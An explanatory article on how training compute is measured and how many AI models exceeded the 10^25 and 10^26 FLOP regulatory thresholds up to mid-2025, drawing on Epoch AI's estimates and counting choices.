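# The number of AI models trained above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

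## What 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP mean, and how models are counted

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers do to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers measure it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. Training a large model takes so many steps that people write the totals as powers of ten. 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much.

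The figures 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP matter because governments, from 2023 on, wrote them into rules for advanced AI as compute thresholds, which sort models by whether their training compute is above or below a fixed amount. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, *Data on AI Models*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, listed more than thirty models above that threshold.

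The models above each threshold are hard to count, partly because most developers don't disclose their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. People who agree on every estimate can still report different totals if they differ on what counts as a model and when it starts to exist.

### A total and a speed

FLOP, a count of floating-point operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip or computer performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take tens of thousands of them.

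The mistake turns up in policy writing too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as often measured in operations per second, then lists 10^25 and 10^26, which only make sense as totals. (A computer with a speed of 10^26 FLOP/s would need about a hundred billion of Nvidia's H100 chips.)

Some rules use both total operations and operations per second. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set one reporting threshold at 10^26 total operations for a model and another at 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at that speed. A real training run would take longer, because none reaches the theoretical maximum.

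### Two ways to calculate training compute

A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one, and adjusts the parameters as it goes. For most language models this gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the guide to its database, explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as much computation, adding another 4 FLOP. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens count each time.

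Meta published the figures needed to test the rule on Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports. This is well above the 10^25 threshold and well below the 10^26 one.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for any given token. For these models, the rule should include only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens, and gets 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above 10^25.

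The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well under 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%, and works through the calculation for ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, which each have a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, and multiplying the chip time, peak speed and utilisation gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

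Because that 30% is an assumption, Epoch AI prefers the parameter-and-token rule when it has enough information to use either method. The two are consistent for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta ran up to 16,384 H100 chips at about 400 trillion FLOP/s each, 41% of their peak. At that pace, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 67 days, a plausible length for such a run. When a developer discloses neither set of details, estimates rely on test scores, spending or the hardware a company is known to own, and have much wider margins of error.

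An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it does 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time takes about 2,900 chips, and reaching 10^26 takes about 29,000. A single chip would need 800 years to reach the lower threshold. The table compares the two thresholds with some well-known models, using the same assumptions about chips. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

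| Model or line | Training compute (FLOP) | Kind of figure | H100 chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 3.1 × 10^23 | Published table, 2022 | 92 |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 2.5 × 10^24 | Published table, 2022 | 730 |
| Lower threshold | 10^25 | | 2,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Reported by Meta, 2024 | 11,100 |
| Upper threshold | 10^26 | | 29,000 |

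In money, a model at 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars to train on the hardware of mid-2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

### Which operations belong in the total

Neither calculation specifies which stages of training to count. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of data (pre-training) and then train it further, for example to follow instructions or to reason (post-training). Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, the main form of post-training, used little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. That part of their argument is dated because they were writing before reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

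A recital of the EU AI Act, by contrast, counts the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model). Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The guidelines exclude failed experiments and safety tests. When a developer distils a model by training it to imitate a larger "parent" model, they also exclude the compute that went into the parent.

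The Commission's exclusion of a parent model's compute is contestable. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for a hard cap on training compute, adds the larger model's compute to that of the distilled one. A small model distilled from a very large one could therefore be far below 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's definition but far above it if the larger model's compute is included.

Epoch AI's documentation is also inconsistent about fine-tuning. *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, while the page on estimation assigns fine-tuning to a separate column. The difference is too small to move most older models across a threshold, but it could move a model that is close to one and had a long post-training phase.

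The European Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, regardless of how many digits of precision the chip uses, even though low-precision arithmetic takes fewer resources.

### Where the two numbers came from

The 10^26 FLOP threshold first appeared in regulation with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models above that amount, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It is now defunct, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The 10^25 threshold comes from the EU AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023 and which entered into force in August 2024. Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has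 "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk.

The relevant section of the executive order gives no reason for choosing 10^26 FLOP. It presents the number as a default, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined something better. The EU Act ties its threshold to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it includes no calculation that derives 10^25 from that definition.

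Heim and Koessler, two outside researchers, infer that the US threshold was meant for future models, while the EU threshold was set within the range of the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. In mid-2024 no developer had officially reported a model at 10^26 FLOP, so the US threshold was above the largest existing models. Their interpretation explains the order of magnitude of the thresholds better than the exact figures. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 threshold arbitrary. The legal texts make that hard to dispute, although a round number can be useful as a rough filter even if its exact value is arbitrary.

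### The choices behind a count

Even if everyone agreed on the training compute of every model, a count would still depend on several choices, and published figures often differ because of them.

The distinction that causes the most confusion is between cumulative and annual counts. A cumulative count includes every model above the threshold released up to a given date, while an annual count includes only those released in one year. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) gives a cumulative count of 81 models with confirmed training compute above 10^23 FLOP as of spring 2024, and annual counts of 21 for 2022 and 42 for 2023. A cumulative count can fall only if someone revises an estimate, and it includes models that nobody uses any more. For a regulator planning next year's workload, the annual count is probably more useful.

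Then there is the question of which models are eligible. The two detailed forecasts of spring 2025 both rest on Epoch AI's notable models, a subset of its database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, in its version of June 2026, lists the criteria, of which a model needs to meet only one:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
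- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task;
- historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

The criteria have changed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), one of the two forecasts, used an earlier version that required 1,000 citations and had no 1% rule. In July 2026, the questions-and-answers section of Epoch AI's data page still listed the older citation figure.

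Counting only notable models leaves out many models far below the largest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the other forecast, put at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. The restriction should matter much less near the top, because a model that cost tens of millions of dollars easily passes the cost test. But once the most expensive model costs more than 100 times as much as a model at 10^25 FLOP, the cheaper model will fail the cost test under the 1% rule and will have to qualify as notable in some other way.

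Missing data is probably a bigger problem. According to Epoch AI's guide to the fields in its database, only 1,429 of the 3,731 models have a training compute figure. For 2023, Epoch AI knew of 70 notable base models but had compute figures for only 44. A simple count leaves out any model without a figure, however large, unless the person counting infers one. Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 models above the threshold and kept a separate list of 86 models without figures that might also have been above it.

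Epoch AI dates a model by the day it was published, announced or released. If a company trains a model in autumn and releases it in February, the model counts toward the later year, and a model that the company never reveals is not counted in any year. The count for the most recent period is always too low at first, because less prominent models can take months to reach the database. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data for their April 2025 forecast for this reason. A government can count models earlier. The executive order covered "ongoing or planned" training, so its reports would have included models before the public had heard of them.

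A single large training run can lead to many products. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as a base model and as a post-trained "Instruct" version, and outside developers have made many further variants from the published parameters. Epoch AI counts all of these as one model. It also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one, because R1 is a post-trained version of V3. This rule keeps the numbers manageable and reflects that the large training run happened only once. But some post-trained versions are important in their own right, and, as Epoch AI concedes, the count would be higher under a law that treats each released version as a separate model.

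## 2023 to mid-2025: from the first model above 10^25 FLOP to thirty-three

For almost eight months after its release in March 2023, GPT-4 was the only publicly known model above 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed thirty-three, from twelve developers. The count rose mainly because other developers reached GPT-4's scale and a few of them trained at that scale repeatedly, rather than because training runs grew larger. Of the twenty-five models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate, twenty-two used between half and two and a half times as much compute as GPT-4.

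### GPT-4

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, about seven months before its release. So the first model above 10^25 FLOP existed in 2022, although counts based on public releases start in 2023.

OpenAI did not disclose the training compute. Epoch AI's estimate, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is a calculation from the training hardware and the length of the run. The inputs that people usually quote come from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published technical details that they had gathered from many sources. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that repeats such details, gives about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. With the A100's peak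 speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, the middle of each range gives:

25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Using the low ends of both ranges gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and using the high ends gives 2.4 × 10^25. The utilisation is poor by later standards. *GPT-4 Tokens* attributes this partly to hardware failures, which repeatedly forced OpenAI to restart the run from a saved copy.

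The number of chips is uncertain. A year later, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), also from SemiAnalysis, gave the same total compute and duration but only about 20,000 A100s, which would require utilisation of 40% to 44%. The lowest combination of these inputs (20,000 chips, 32%, 90 days) still comes to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4 is above the threshold on any of them. Both sets of figures come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement on the total is not independent confirmation. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still used a duration of 90 to 100 days.

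Few organisations could have followed OpenAI straight away. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. The training run cost only about $40 million in energy and hardware depreciation, because the chips remained useful afterwards. A developer who could rent chips, or already owned them for other reasons, faced a cost closer to $40 million.

### Three more by the end of 2023

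The next three models arrived within about a month of each other. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from its test scores.

Inflection AI, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, followed on 22 November with Inflection-2, which it reported training on 5,000 H100 chips with about 10^25 FLOP (*Inflection-2*, 2023). This is the only one of the thirty-three entries for which Epoch AI took the FLOP total directly from the developer's announcement.

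The company didn't say how long the run took, but its figures can be checked for plausibility. It used 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s. Patel and Nishball put labs' best utilisation in this format at 35%. At that rate, 5,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reach 10^25 FLOP in 33 days.

By SemiAnalysis's figures, OpenAI's 25,000 A100s had delivered only about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A start-up with a fifth as many chips was doing more arithmetic per second than OpenAI had a year earlier, because it used a newer chip and lower precision. I think this explains much of what happened in 2024.

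Inflection AI put Inflection-2's training compute at 10^25 FLOP, but it rounded the total, so the true figure could be slightly below the threshold. The company also placed the model in the same compute class as Google's PaLM 2 Large, which is not on Epoch AI's list.

Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes a large fleet of TPUv4s, Google's own chips, in pods of 4,096 spread over several data centres. It doesn't give the number of pods or the length of the run, so the hardware calculation can't produce a single answer. Cottier and colleagues rate a TPUv4 at 28% of the performance of an H100, or roughly 277 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, one pod would perform 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about thirteen pods, or 53,000 chips, and doing so in 50 days would take twice as many.

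Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra was trained with 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, based on what is known of the hardware and an inference from the model's test scores. Patel and Nishball also put its compute at about GPT-4's level or higher, so it seems fairly safe to place the model above 10^25 FLOP even if the exact figure is uncertain.

These four models match the first dated tally. Kumar and Manning, using Epoch AI's data, count four notable models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and none a year earlier.

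### The start of systematic tracking

Epoch AI began tracking models by training compute as well as notability in April 2024, when Rahman and colleagues published a dataset of models above 10^23 FLOP and said they would keep it up to date. The dataset had 81 confirmed and 86 possible entries.

To find candidates, they took the top model from every benchmark with more than 100 results on Papers With Code, a site that collected research papers and test results. They also examined every model there with at least a billion parameters, and every model with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the main public repository of AI models. Then they ran web searches in fifteen languages and read the first hundred results for each keyword. Searching the Chinese engine Baidu for phrases such as "trillion parameter" was especially productive. Searches of the scholarly literature found nothing that the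 other methods had missed.

The 86 possible models came from a different filter. Rahman and colleagues started with models from 2022 onwards whose compute they didn't know. They removed fine-tuned versions and anything with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion pieces of training data, then reviewed the rest by hand. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora as examples of notable models with undisclosed compute. Claude 3 Opus and Sora are now both on the list above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI later inferred a figure for Claude 3 Opus from its test scores, and Sora was included because of the quality of its videos and the chips OpenAI had.

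So the count can rise without a new release, when someone finds a way to estimate the compute of a model that is already out. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), in its version of 22 October 2024, included 127 known and 94 unconfirmed models above 10^23 FLOP, but mentioned only "a few" that likely surpassed 10^25. At least seventeen of the thirty-three were out by then. The wording may have been left over from an earlier version of the page, which first appeared in June.

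### 2024: more models, but not larger ones

In the first three months of 2024, developers released or announced seven of the models on the list, more than in all of 2023. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-4 in January. In February, Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, the French start-up Mistral released Mistral Large, and OpenAI announced Sora. In March, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, Inflection AI released Inflection-2.5, and the Saudi oil company Aramco presented Metabrain.

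Ten more models came by December, bringing the total for 2024 to seventeen. Eight developers had their first model above the threshold that year: Zhipu, Mistral, Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Nvidia, Meta and xAI.

The largest estimates for models from 2024 are 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, which is below Gemini Ultra's 5.0 × 10^25. Epoch AI gives no estimate for Sora, for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 or for Google's video generator Veo 2, so one of these could have been larger. Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that every model released since GPT-4 had used roughly the same amount of compute, because nobody had yet managed to put much more into a single model. They said OpenAI had obtained more chips but had mostly used them for models such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were smaller than GPT-4 and cheaper to run.

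Small models can still pass the threshold if they train on enough data. A developer with millions of users has good reason to train them this way, because a small model saves money each time someone uses it. Commercial success can therefore add models to the count without setting a new record for training compute.

Open models also passed 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024. In April, the largest model that anyone could download was Falcon-180B, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which Rahman and colleagues put at about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10^25 FLOP) in June and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July, both with downloadable parameters.

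The published tallies for this period don't quite agree with the release dates of the models on the later list:

| Date | Published tally | Models on the mid-2025 list released by then |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 21 |
| Mid-April 2025 | 30 | 29 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 33 |

The first three tallies come from Kumar and Manning, who cite Epoch AI's own counts for the 24 and the 30. OpenAI's o3 accounts for part of the difference because OpenAI announced it in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, just after the third tally. Dating o3 by its announcement changes the right-hand column to 22 at the end of 2024 and 30 in mid-April. The remaining gap of two probably comes from models that Epoch AI re-estimated or dropped. It is small compared with the growth over the year, but it means that subtracting one published tally from another doesn't give the exact number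 of releases in between.

When Epoch AI announced the April tally, it mentioned six new models in two months. These were probably xAI's Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which all date from mid-February to early April. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP.

### How Epoch AI compiled the thirty-three

The search for models above 10^25 FLOP was narrower and more thorough than the one for 10^23. Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware to train at this scale: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at other organisations in its database of notable models. All seven companies except Microsoft ended up on the list.

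To catch models from less obvious developers, Epoch AI searched results on common language model tests, such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). It also checked two leaderboards, HELM and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. A model became a candidate if it matched or beat the lowest score among three models that Epoch AI believed to be at or above 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). Epoch AI also checked the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

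For Chinese models, it used two further rankings, CompassRank and CompassArena, and a lower cutoff. It looked at every Chinese model that scored above models known to be just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B and Yi Lightning, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI.

Clearing these bars only made a model a candidate, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same compute. By 2025, a model could beat the original GPT-4 on many tests with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI therefore had to estimate the training compute of each candidate. Where the developer had published parameters and training data, or enough about the hardware, it used the two standard calculations. For Mistral Large, it worked backwards from the known cost of training, dividing it by what a French cloud provider charged for chips.

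For many of the best-known models, none of this information was available, so Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, a method it called benchmark imputation. For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute was known. It then read off the compute that matched the score of the model whose compute was undisclosed, and took the median across tests. To avoid overestimating the compute of recent models, it fitted the curves only to models that used compute at least as efficiently as the Llama 3 family.

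The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as o1 and o3. They do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without any extra training, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI included o1 and o3 because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and it had the chips to do so.

Video generators needed another approach because their developers don't report results on shared tests. Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, for which Meta had reported slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI judged that both models were probably above the threshold. It later added Veo 3. Epoch AI put two strong Chinese video models, Kling and Seedance, on a separate list of twenty-two borderline cases.

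Epoch AI put no image generators on the list. The developer of Stable Diffusion 3 had reported using less than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold, and some highly ranked image models came from companies that probably couldn't have afforded 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models at this scale and found none, so the final list has thirty models that work mainly with language and three that make videos.

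The procedure is good at finding public models that do well on tests, but it would be much worse at finding a large model that performed badly.

### Who crossed the threshold, and how often

The table lists the thirty-three models by developer and year of release, or year of announcement for Sora and Llama 4 Behemoth. The numbers are Epoch AI's estimates in units of 10^25 FLOP. The letters show the basis for each figure: *r* for reported by the developer, *c* for calculated from details of the model, hardware or cost, *i* for inferred at least partly from test scores or a developer's remarks, and *g* for little more than an informed guess. A *g* without a number means that Epoch AI believed the model was above the threshold but gave no figure.

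| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2.1 c), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 i) | GPT-4o (3.8 i), o1 (g), Sora (g) | GPT-4.5 (6.4 i), GPT-4.1 (g), o3 (g) | 8 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 i) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 i), Veo 2 (g) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (g), Gemini 2.5 Pro (g), Veo 3 (g) | 6 |
| Anthropic | | Claude 3 Opus (1.6 i), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 i) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 i), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0 g), Claude Opus 4 (15 g) | 5 |
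| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 (1.0 r) | Inflection-2.5 (1.0 i) | | 2 |
| Zhipu | | GLM-4 (1.2 c), GLM-4-Plus (3.6 i) | | 2 |
| Mistral | | Mistral Large (1.1 c), Mistral Large 2 (2.1 i) | | 2 |
| Meta | | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 c) | Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2 c) | 2 |
| xAI | | Grok-2 (3.0 c) | Grok-3 (46 c) | 2 |
| Aramco | | Metabrain AI (1.1 c) | | 1 |
| ByteDance | | Doubao-pro (2.5 c) | | 1 |
| Nvidia | | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 c) | | 1 |
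| Huawei | | | Pangu Ultra (1.1 c) | 1 |
| All | 4 | 17 | 12 | 33 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed nineteen of the thirty-three models, and their share grew from seven of the seventeen released in 2024 to nine of the twelve released in the first half of 2025. Three developers had crossed the threshold by the end of 2023 and eleven by the end of 2024, but Huawei was the only new one in the first half of 2025. The early growth came largely from companies reaching 10^25 FLOP for the first time, and the later growth from a small group that routinely trained at this scale.

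OpenAI's total depends on whether its reasoning models count as separate models. If o1 and o3 are post-trained versions of GPT-4o, Epoch AI's usual rule would exclude them, leaving OpenAI with six models.

Four developers trained only one model above 10^25 FLOP, and a second wasn't always much of an advance. In November 2023, Inflection AI was looking forward to training larger models on its full cluster of 22,000 chips, and invited applicants to join it "as we scale 100x from here". Its only later model on the list is Inflection-2.5, which the company said used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Taken literally, and using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI listed Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because it assumed that a model that outperformed Inflection-2 had used at least as much compute.

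Meta's second entry is Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in April 2025 but was still training when Epoch AI compiled the list. The estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore for an unfinished run.

Counting Google as American, US companies developed twenty-six of the models, Chinese companies four, Mistral two and Aramco one. Mistral is the only developer on the list based in the European Union, whose AI Act uses the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

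The list has few Chinese models. It includes none from DeepSeek, despite the attention the company got in January 2025, and none from Alibaba, whose Qwen2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, falls about a fifth short of the threshold. Both companies had models that competed with some of the thirty-three, so the models with the most training compute were not necessarily the best.

### How fast the count grew

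From the end of 2023 to mid-2025, a period of a year and a half, the cumulative count went from 4 to 33. As an annual growth factor, that is:

(33 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 4.1

Growth slowed sharply over the period, which the average doesn't show. During 2024 the count grew by a factor of six according to the published tallies, or a little over five according to release dates. Going by release dates, 14 or 15 of the models were out by the end of June 2024, depending on whether Doubao-pro, which ByteDance launched in May and updated in October, is included. The count then grew by a factor of only about 2.3 over the next twelve months. If the sixfold annual growth of 2024 had continued, there would have been almost 60 models by mid-2025, rather than 33.

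The number of new models per month still rose, from 1.4 in 2024 (seventeen models) to two in the first half of 2025 (twelve models). Epoch AI has put the 2024 average at roughly two a month, which would mean the pace hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. That estimate fits Epoch AI's higher tally for 2024 better than it fits the release dates. With numbers this small, re-dating a few models is enough to change whether releases appear to be speeding up or holding steady.

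A falling growth factor is normal for a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning count 2 notable models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2020, 9 at the end of 2021, 29 at the end of 2022 and 54 at the end of 2023. The annual growth factor fell from 4.5 to 3.2, then 1.9, while the number of new models rose each year, from 7 to 20 to 25. Above 10^24 FLOP, they count 3 models at the end of 2021, 8 a year later and 19 a year after that. A handful of releases can multiply the count several times when a threshold is new, but not once dozens of models have passed it.

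The count above 10^25 FLOP still grew unusually fast in its second year. It rose sixfold, while the count above 10^24 had risen less than threefold in its own second year. This may be partly because Epoch AI searched harder for models near the top and inferred the compute of models whose developers disclosed nothing. But the supply of chips had also grown. Patel and Nishball calculated in June 2024 that a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which several companies were then racing to build, could repeat GPT-4's training run in four days. A company with such a cluster would need only a modest share of its time to train another model above 10^25 FLOP.

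## How far the mid-2025 count could be wrong

The evidence for the thirty-three models on Epoch AI's list varies widely. Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of data it trained on, so anyone can check its training compute. The evidence for Google's Veo 3 was little more than the quality of its videos and Google's large supply of chips. Depending on the standard of proof, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 could be anywhere from nine to fifty-five.

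### Nine, twenty-three, thirty-three or fifty-five

Epoch AI graded each of the 33 entries as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. It also identified 22 models that it believed were under the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out.

| Evidence accepted | Models added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | Doubao-pro, GLM-4, Grok-2, Grok-3, Inflection-2, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra | 9 |
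| Low-precision | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Inflection-2.5, Metabrain, Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 | 23 |
| Speculative | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 33 |
| Not ruled out | 22 borderline models | 55 |

The grades describe how well Epoch AI knew a model's training compute, not how likely the model was to be above the threshold. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, but Epoch AI thought training probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is entirely above 10^25. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is low-precision because it relies on a remark about the cost of training, but its range also starts just above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25. A count that includes only the nine high-precision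 models leaves out both.

The same strict reader would keep GLM-4, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, though the case for it is weaker. For a later version of GLM-4 with the same compute figure, Epoch AI took the ten trillion training tokens from the developer, but the 200 billion parameters from a speculative estimate that gave no source. Its notes allow for a tenfold error in either direction. With 160 billion parameters, GLM-4 would be below 10^25 FLOP.

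The list doesn't give error margins for its grades. Epoch AI's wider database does for a similar scale, where "confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% confidence. If every high-precision figure on the list could be off by a factor of 3, only Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3 would be clear of the threshold, and Grok-2 would be right on it. But Meta itself reported the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, so the real margin there is far smaller. The labels also aren't always consistent. The database's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, while Epoch AI's data from mid-2026 marks GPT-4 as "likely".

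GPT-4 also shows how little can separate the 33 models from the 22. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4, 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, includes the 10^25 threshold, as do the intervals for many of the 22 borderline models. Epoch AI's best guess was above the threshold for GPT-4 and below it for the 22. The total would be 55 only if Epoch AI were wrong about all 22 and right about all 33, which is very unlikely.

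### Inferring compute from test scores

Seven of the fourteen low-precision estimates come mainly from benchmark imputation, and two more use it in part. In this method, Epoch AI compares a model's test scores with S-shaped curves fitted to efficient reference models whose compute is known.

The S-shape comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which looked at 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. Overall performance rose fairly smoothly with scale, along an S-curve. In its simplest form, with scores running from 0 to 1, the curve and its inverse are:

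score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

x = m + (1 ÷ k) × ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

Here x is the logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores one half, and k sets the steepness. Inverting the curve gives the estimate of x, which is most reliable in the middle of the curve. At a score of 95%, a difference of one percentage point changes the estimate about five times as much as at 50%, so a test that the best models have nearly mastered gives little information about their compute.

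Even a test far from that ceiling gives a noisy estimate of compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that scores rise by around 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. The standard error on a single model's score is often about 3 points, equivalent on that slope to a factor of 1.8 in compute. That is large enough to justify using many tests and taking the median.

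The choice of reference models matters even more. In the same data, Llama 3.1 70B scored 45% with an estimated 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, while GPT-4 scored 33% with more than twice the compute. A curve fitted to older models such as GPT-4 would therefore greatly overestimate the compute used to train newer ones. Limiting the reference set to efficient models reduces this problem, but developers kept improving efficiency after Llama 3. For this reason, Epoch AI didn't impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

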